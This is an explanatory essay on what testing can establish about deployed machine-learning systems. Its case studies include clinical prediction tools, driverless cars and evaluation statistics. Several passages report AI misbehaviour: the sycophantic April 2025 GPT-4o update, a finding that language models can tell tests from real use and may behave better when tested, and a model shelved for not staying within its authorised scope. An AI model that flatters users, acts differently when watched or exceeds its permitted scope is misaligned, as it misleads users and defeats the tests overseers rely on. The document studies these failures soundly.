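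Obermeyer and colleagues report that cost appeared to be an effective substitute for health by some measures of predictive accuracy. They found the fault by comparing a separate measure, signs of uncontrolled illness, among patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker. They estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of patients receiving extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

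### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies medical records software to many US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) evaluated the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Only 843 of the flagged stays, about 12%, involved sepsis. The model identified 183 sepsis patients who didn't receive antibiotics in time, the group for whom an alert would have been most useful.

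In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study of Epic's tool, blamed the labels used to train it. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics or a laboratory test. A model trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss, rather than when it begins.

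The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a high score after the order may be accurate, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

The cause is less certain here than in the pneumonia study. Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently, and Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition. The model was also used in a different hospital, with different patients. Nobody retrained it with one of these factors changed at a time, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.76–0.83 to 0.63 each caused.

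### Faults that do not depend on neural networks

Epic's first model was a penalised logistic regression, not a neural network. It turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, with a penalty that discourages large weights. It is close to the simplest digit classifier and normally uses the same cross-entropy loss, so training also fits it to the recorded labels, whatever those labels measure. Obermeyer and colleagues' explanation also doesn't depend on the algorithm's design, because any model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce differences in spending between equally ill patients.

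The lesson about shortcuts carries over less well. A regression can use only the variables that its developers supply, so it could not have learned to use a metal token in the corner of an X-ray. Epic's model could rely on antibiotics only because its developers included them as an input. Someone with access to a regression's weights can also see which inputs raise the score, although outsiders often don't have that access. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the Michigan researchers criticised the model's secrecy. Zech and colleagues had full access to their network, but they could not tell from its nearly seven million parameters which features it was using.

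### Sepsis models that kept their accuracy

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it isn't a neural network either. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains it on local data, using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. The definition, Sepsis-3, requires signs of organ failure around the time of a suspected infection.

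*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed this version in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 patient visits. The version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, still running in the background, had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version did better at every site, and easier patients can't explain the improvement because both versions scored the same patients.

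Sepsis Watch, a recurrent neural network (a design that processes a patient's measurements in sequence), also did well outside Duke University. Duke trained it on records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since November 2018. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio and found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960. The model's developers helped run the test, which was retrospective and so does not show how the network would perform in live use there.

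| Model | Design | Sepsis cases in the training data | AUC the developers reported | AUC found elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic, version 1 | Logistic regression | Billing codes | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 in Michigan |
| Epic, version 2 | Boosted trees, tuned at each site | Clinical criteria | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems |
| Sepsis Watch | Recurrent neural network | Clinical criteria | 0.88 and 0.94 in two tests at Duke | 0.91–0.96 in Ohio |

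The preprint of the Sepsis Watch study, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, also gives 0.83 as the network's original AUC, without explaining the discrepancy. The network's AUC in Ohio was higher than both 0.83 and 0.88, but at three of the four departments it was slightly below the 0.94 from Duke's test on data from a later period.

The two successful models learned from clinical measurements instead of bills, which is probably partly why they succeeded. But Epic changed the labels, the design and the amount of local training at once, so we can't tell from comparing its two versions which change mattered most. The study also scored both versions against Sepsis-3, which favours the version trained on it. Valan and colleagues attribute their result partly to varied training data (30% of the Duke patients were Black), but they did not compare their network with one trained on a less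 varied group.

Some of the difference comes from the patients. Sepsis Watch was tested only on the first 36 hours after arrival in an emergency department, where sepsis seems easier to predict. In the study of Epic's second version, the AUC was 0.90 and 0.92 at the two health systems where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and 0.82 and 0.85 at the two where most began later.

A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. At MetroHealth in Ohio, where Epic's second version had its best AUC, 1.8% of the patients in the analysis developed sepsis. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, the model wrongly flags about 4% of the other patients. Among 1,000 patients, it would flag about 11 of the 18 with sepsis and 39 of the 982 without it, so only about one alert in five would be correct. Across the four health systems, 13% to 26% of alerts were correct.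 The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more sepsis cases than it expected.

The study may overstate the model's performance for two reasons. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model's alerts may also have affected the labels. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected when a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

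Alerts can also distort the data used to train the next model. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, an earlier study of Sepsis Watch, points out that an alert may lead clinicians to treat a patient who never develops sepsis. If the treatment prevented it, the patient's record shows the warning signs but no sepsis. A network retrained on many such records could learn that those signs are harmless.

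### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users too readily. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

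OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the main account of the cause. OpenAI trains ChatGPT models by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

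The update combined this signal with changes to memory and newer data, among others, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose that a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer earns more reward only while

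$$(1-w) + 0.4w > 0.7(1-w) + 0.9w$$

which means that $w$ must be below 0.375. Starting from a weight of 0.2, either of two changes that each add 0.1 leaves the frank answer ahead. Both together raise the weight to 0.4, and training then favours flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release gave conflicting results. Its standard evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users (an A/B test), and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but did not specifically report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk. The company trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

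The A/B test had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, because both relied partly on whether users liked an answer. A model that had learned to please users would therefore tend to do well on both. Similarly, the health algorithm would have passed a test on held-out cost data. The testers' impressions were vague but useful because they did not depend on user feedback.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but tentative. The company calls it an early assessment and writes that the changes "may have played a part". OpenAI could test the explanation directly by retraining the model without the feedback signal and measuring how often it flatters users, but its account does not include such a test. The company later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B test results were good.

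### How common such failures are

A well-investigated case shows that a failure can happen and sometimes why, but estimating how often it happens also requires knowing how many similar systems work. Twenty published failures could come from 25 systems or from 2,000. Researchers may be more likely to investigate a system that already looks suspicious, while companies have reason to publicise their successes, so the published cases could make failures look more or less common than they are.

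Systematic reviews are somewhat better evidence. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies of Epic's first sepsis model, covering 922,754 cases, and found an average AUC of 0.65. The low result in Michigan was therefore not a fluke, but results varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. Models from the same company can also differ greatly in how well they transfer. Epic's model for predicting which patients will return to hospital did almost as well as Epic reported, with an average AUC of 0.70 compared with 0.73.

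In 2020, many groups published models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2021) reviewed this work and concluded that none of the models it identified was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, underlying biases or both. The reviewers had not picked out known failures, so their finding is better evidence about the field than a single case would be. However, they judged how researchers had built and tested the models, and a model from a poor study might still work. The papers also came from the first year of the pandemic, when researchers were working in a hurry, so the finding does not show how often medical AI fails in general.

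A 2026 review of sepsis research, *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, states that results as good as those of Sepsis Watch are uncommon at other hospitals. This could be because few models transfer well or because few have been tested fairly. Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly adopt sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using Epic's first model.

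## What test results can establish about a deployed system

A developer can put an upper bound on a system's failure rate without any theory of how the system works. This requires a random sample of cases, a way to distinguish success from failure, and a calculation that is the same for neural networks, surgical operations and parachutes.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on each case with probability $p$, independently of the other cases. The chance that it gets through $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If this chance is below 5% for some value of $p$, a clean test is good evidence against that value. The limit is therefore the $p$ for which $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Taking logarithms gives

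$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. A run of 300 tests with no failures supports a failure rate of at most 1%, and a run of three million with no failures supports a rate of at most one in a million.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without complications. They credited it to Hanley and gave it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without complications can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

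If the tests find failures, a larger number replaces the 3. It is 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 17.0 for ten, so one failure in 300 tests supports a limit of about 1.6%.

The 95% describes the method, which gives too low a limit in at most 5% of tests. It isn't the probability that a particular system's failure rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what else we know about the system.

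Adding several of these limits together makes a system look worse than the evidence supports. Suppose one program finds the digits on an envelope, another reads them, and each passes 300 separate tests. The upper limit on each program's failure rate is 1%, and the limit on the sum of the two rates is also 1%, not 2%. This is because the chance of two clean runs is about $e^{-300(p_1+p_2)}$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the failure rates, and it falls below 5% once $p_1+p_2$ exceeds 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for compounding pessimism in this way.

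### Failure rates too low to test

The most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

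Running many copies of a system at once shortens testing, but not enough to measure very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

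Faster testing is more promising for a digit classifier than for a flight computer, which has to process ten or more inputs every second. A computer can classify three million digits quickly, but someone also has to establish the right answer for each one. At five seconds per image, that is about two years of full-time work. Butler and Finelli note that for conventional software, too, checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

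Fixing each fault as it appears has limited benefit. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control program whose developers did this. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it removes less risk. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network can do the same, because it changes the network's behaviour in ways that the earlier tests did not cover.

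Engineers often combine several unreliable parts so that one can catch another's mistakes. Two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million if their failures were independent. But if all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each program fails a tenth of the time, both fail on one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same inputs. Goel and colleagues found that language models also make similar mistakes to one another.

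Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much a clean record should reassure someone who starts with no opinion about a program. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs for another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 1% chance of lasting another 99,000. The observer needs strong prior beliefs about the program's reliability to be confident of much more than this, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, also recommend using all available prior information, because a deliberately cautious limit can mislead people who use it in later decisions. A good theory of generalisation could supply such information about a neural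 network.

Safety engineers have long accepted that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate through probabilistic testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends such testing but also recognises this limitation.

### Evidence from driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. US drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

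Estimating the death rate is harder than showing that it is below a given limit. After $x$ deaths, the margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate, so knowing the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars.

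Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven nearly the smaller distance of 275 million miles, mostly with paying passengers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* puts its total at 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. *Data*, an Arizona news article, reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. If we count only this death, regardless of fault, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Clubic also reports that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The comparison with human drivers is also rough, because the human figure includes motorways and Waymo's analysis covers only city streets.

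Less severe crashes are common enough to give a much clearer answer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower. With 64 crashes, the margin of error is about 25% of Waymo's rate, so chance can't explain the difference. Waymo had 71% fewer crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 76% fewer in Phoenix, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

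Waymo's own analysis of all 271 million miles gives 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than expected for human drivers. Clubic's figure of 55 crashes avoided implies about 3 crashes instead of the expected 58. Even at the 95% upper limit for 3 observed crashes, the reduction would be about 87%. Most of the remaining doubt is about the comparison with human drivers. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like data exist, and adjusts the human rate for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gain may come from automatic emergency braking.

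The arithmetic also assumes that the car and its use stay the same. Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's conclusion on that assumption, in a mailing-list discussion quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). Waymo has expanded into new cities and onto motorways. In May 2026 it paused its motorway service to improve how the cars handled construction sites, a problem that millions of miles on city streets could not have ruled out.

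### When the arithmetic fails

First, the test cases must represent those the system will handle in use. Suppose a digit classifier makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen images, which gives a limit of 0.1% on its error rate. If 1% of the images are barred sevens, the test contained only about 30 of them, and the limit for barred sevens is 10%. A post office in a country where most people bar their sevens would have to use the 10% limit.

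The cases must also be independent. If 3,000 X-rays come from 30 patients, with 100 images each, the system may succeed or fail on most of a patient's images together. With $m$ images per patient and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for two of them, the $n$ images are worth roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 reduces 3,000 images to the equivalent of 59 and raises the limit for a clean test from 0.1% to about 5%.

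The recorded answers have to be correct, too, because a test counts disagreements with its labels, and the audits found many wrong ones.

Using the test set to choose or adjust a model tends to make its measured error rate too low. Suppose a team builds 1,000 versions that are all wrong on 10% of inputs, and tests each on the same 1,000 images. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the best one will have a measured error rate of about 7% by luck. Similar versions share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, and testing the chosen version on a fresh test set removes it.

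Finally, the model must behave in use as it did in the test. A hospital may change a threshold, or a developer may update the model or its standing instructions. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, so a model might behave better in a test than in use.

### Underspecification

Even a well-designed test can fail to show which of several models the developer has. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently under other conditions.

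One of their examples is a standard epidemic model without a neural network. At the start of an epidemic, the number of infectious people grows as

$$e^{(\beta - 1/D)\,t}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which each of them infects others and $D$ is how many days they remain infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. If it is 0.1 per day, both rows of the table fit the counts equally well.

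| Days infectious, $D$ | Infection rate per day, $\beta$ | Share of people infectious at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 30% |

Held-out counts from the same weeks wouldn't help, because the two versions give the same results for those weeks. A doctor who knew how long patients remained infectious could immediately choose between them.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in deep networks. They trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. The copies had almost identical accuracy on ImageNet's ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on pixelated ones. The accuracy of networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

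The experiments show that the usual test can't distinguish the copy that handles pixelated images well from the one that does not, but this doesn't mean that networks with good test scores usually fail. D'Amour and colleagues recommend additional tests for the conditions that matter in use. This works when developers can name those conditions in advance.

### Accuracy on old and new data

Comparisons between models with different scores are more encouraging. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models ranked in nearly the same order, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one.

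This is good evidence that years of competition on the same test images had not made the rankings meaningless. If developers had mostly learned to exploit the old test set, the later models should have gained less on the new one. The fall in accuracy may also have been partly an artefact. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the selection method for the new ImageNet images had made them harder. After correcting for this, they estimated a drop of 3.6 points instead of 11.7.

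Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to larger changes in the data's source in *Accuracy on the Line*. They tested many kinds of model on tasks such as identifying animals in photos from wildlife cameras in new places and classifying land use in later satellite images. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old data, using suitably scaled axes, the points typically fell close to a straight line.

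Developers can use such a line to choose between models, but they still need labelled examples from the new source to locate it. A classifier with 95% accuracy on its original test might get 90% on the new data or only 60%. The result is also compatible with underspecification, which concerns how much models with the same accuracy on the original test differ on the new data.

Miller and colleagues already knew of exceptions, including microscope images of tissue from a different hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney et al., 2022) reported cases where models that scored higher on the old data did worse on the new data. It warned that researchers who keep only the models that score best on the old data may never notice this. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks showed a similar, though statistically uncertain, pattern.

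Faulty labels can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on the original data source and accuracy on a new one. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can happen when a network fits wrong labels by using many features that are irrelevant to the task. As in benign overfitting, these features can be nearly harmless on inputs from the original source, but they can cause errors when the source changes. Larger training sets did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

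### Calibration and conformal prediction

The tests described so far produce one failure rate for all cases, but users often need to know which answers are doubtful so that a person can check them. A model's probabilities can help if they are calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were often overconfident. Dividing all the scores by one number before the softmax corrected most of this without changing any top prediction. This number is the same temperature setting that the chess models used. Developers choose it using held-out examples, so the correction suits inputs from the same source as those examples. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig et al., 2019) found that calibration generally became worse as the inputs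 moved further from the training data.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the 1990s, comes with a guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of answers that contains the recorded label with a chosen probability. To get 90% coverage for a digit classifier, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 99 labelled images that played no part in training.
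2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to its recorded label, so that surprising labels get high scores.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose that it is 0.70.
4. For each new image, report every digit whose score would be at most 0.70, which means every digit with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the network gives a clear seven a 0.98 probability of being 7, the set contains only 7. If it gives an open-topped shape a 0.55 probability of being 4 and 0.40 of being 9, the set contains both.

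The guarantee holds because the new image's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, provided the image comes from the same source as the other 99. The score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the image's correct label is in the set. In general, with $n$ held-out examples and an allowed error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest held-out score, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up to a whole number.

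This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate. A poor network gets larger sets, and one that always reported all ten digits would always include the correct one. The argument does require exchangeability, which means that the 100 examples were just as likely to arrive in any other order. Images from a new kind of scanner break this assumption.

The 90% coverage is also an average over all images. If open-topped nines make up 1% of the images, the sets could miss the label of every one of them and still have 90% coverage overall. A developer who knows about a group in advance can calculate a separate threshold for it if there are enough examples of it. But coverage, like a generalisation bound, is measured against the recorded label, even if that label is wrong.

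*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) adjusts the threshold during use. The method makes the prediction sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success, which keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target even if the source changes. It requires the right answer to each case soon afterwards, which is realistic for tomorrow's electricity demand but less so for a medical diagnosis that takes months to confirm.

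### Monitoring in use

Monitoring provides evidence about the conditions the system actually meets. Suppose a classifier had an error rate of 1% when it was released, and its owner has a person check 1,000 randomly chosen cases each month. The owner would expect about ten errors. An alarm set at 17 or more errors would go off by chance in about 3% of months. If the error rate doubled to 2%, the alarm would have about a 78% chance of going off in the first month.

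For a failure rate of one in a million, the same comparison would need ten million checked cases per month. Monitoring therefore works best for rare failures when they are hard to miss, as car crashes are, and when someone also counts the cases without failures. IIHS found that US companies must report crashes of driverless cars but not the miles they drive, so it could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage. IIHS also had to judge which crashes a human driver would have reported, and estimated that only 22% of the 736 it examined would have been. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the reporting system wasn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

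Some warning signs can be detected without labels. A hospital can notice that its X-rays have become darker since it bought a new scanner, or that the model is flagging twice as many patients as before. But if the images stay the same and doctors start to apply a different definition of the disease, the hospital can't detect the change from the images. Monitoring also finds a fault only after the system has begun to make mistakes, so it is a poor substitute for testing if one mistake could be catastrophic.

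### Rules for aviation and high-risk AI

European aviation guidance combines these kinds of evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It begins with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a camera that helps pilots land, these would include the runway types, weather and distances involved.

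The applicant then has to show that the data cover this domain, keep the test data separate from the training data, and quantify how well the model generalises. The trained model is checked again when engineers transfer it to the aircraft's computer. Defining the domain lets engineers check whether the test inputs are representative, for example by counting how many images show a wet runway at dusk. They can still leave out a condition that nobody has thought of. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI.

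The EU's AI Act imposes broader but less specific duties on developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also examine the data for possible biases. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also guard against data poisoning and, in systems that keep learning, feedback loops.

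Neither article sets a numerical limit on label errors or failure rates, so much will depend on technical standards and on how authorities interpret words such as "appropriate". The duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

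### Safety cases and a cancelled release

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write safety cases. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) provides for safety case reviews before the external launch of models that reach certain dangerous capability levels.

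*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument a developer could make that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model cannot cause a catastrophe. Others are that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would behave well even though it could do harm. An argument from inability can use the rule of three. If a model fails all of 300 attempts at a dangerous task, its success rate with those prompts and tools is probably below 1%. But a determined user might make thousands of attempts or find a better prompt, so the developer also has to argue that the testers tried hard enough.

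A developer's track record gives only limited confidence that its next system will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini consider a method that has succeeded in all $n$ previous uses. Someone with no other information should give it a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of succeeding next time. After ten safe releases, this is about 92%, assuming the next model is no harder to make safe than the previous ones.

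Tests are much better at disproving claims of safety than at proving them. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. But a single failure in 300 runs is enough to make the claim very doubtful, because a system that met it would have less than a 0.03% chance of failing in that many runs.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October. The decision shows that tests can prevent a release when they measure the relevant behaviour and the developer acts on the results. OpenAI's required tests for the sycophantic GPT-4o update had not measured sycophancy. The decision to shelve Astra doesn't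 show how many other faults the tests would have missed.

### Medicines without a known mechanism

Regulators approve medicines mainly because trials show that they are effective and acceptably safe, without requiring a complete explanation of how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and nobody fully understands how lithium stabilises mood. It would be odd to hold every neural network to a stricter standard.

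Networks can also be tested in randomised trials. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. According to results published in The Lancet in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This is strong evidence that the AI-supported programme was at least as good as screening without AI at finding dangerous cancers. The trial didn't require a theory of why the network works, and because it followed what happened to the women, it didn't depend on radiologists' labels being right.

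Medical trials can also miss rare harms. A side effect that doesn't appear among 3,000 patients may still affect one in 1,000. The makers of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, withdrew it in 1999, about a year after its approval in the United States, because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. The trial of a later vaccine against the same virus enrolled around 70,000 infants, largely to check for this risk.

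Test results can go out of date sooner for a neural network than for a drug. A tablet contains the same compound in every hospital, and human bodies change very little from one decade to the next. A network may receive quite different inputs after a few months, and its developer may replace it with a new version under the same name. Such an update can be like changing a drug's active ingredient, which would require new trials, so evidence about the old version does not automatically apply to the new one.

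Pharmacologists can also use partial knowledge to predict effects that no trial has measured. If one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down another, they can expect the second drug to build up in the body. Researchers can seldom make comparable predictions about a neural network. Training on insecure code, for example, had effects they did not expect.

Test results alone can support a modest claim about the conditions they cover, such as an error rate below 1% on the kind of X-ray a hospital takes every day. A theory of generalisation becomes much more important when a developer wants to claim a failure rate too low to measure or extend the result to untested conditions. A developer without such a theory can restrict the system to familiar cases or have a person check its answers. A landing aid that a pilot can overrule needs far less proof than one that lands the aircraft alone, provided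 the pilot notices its mistakes in time.
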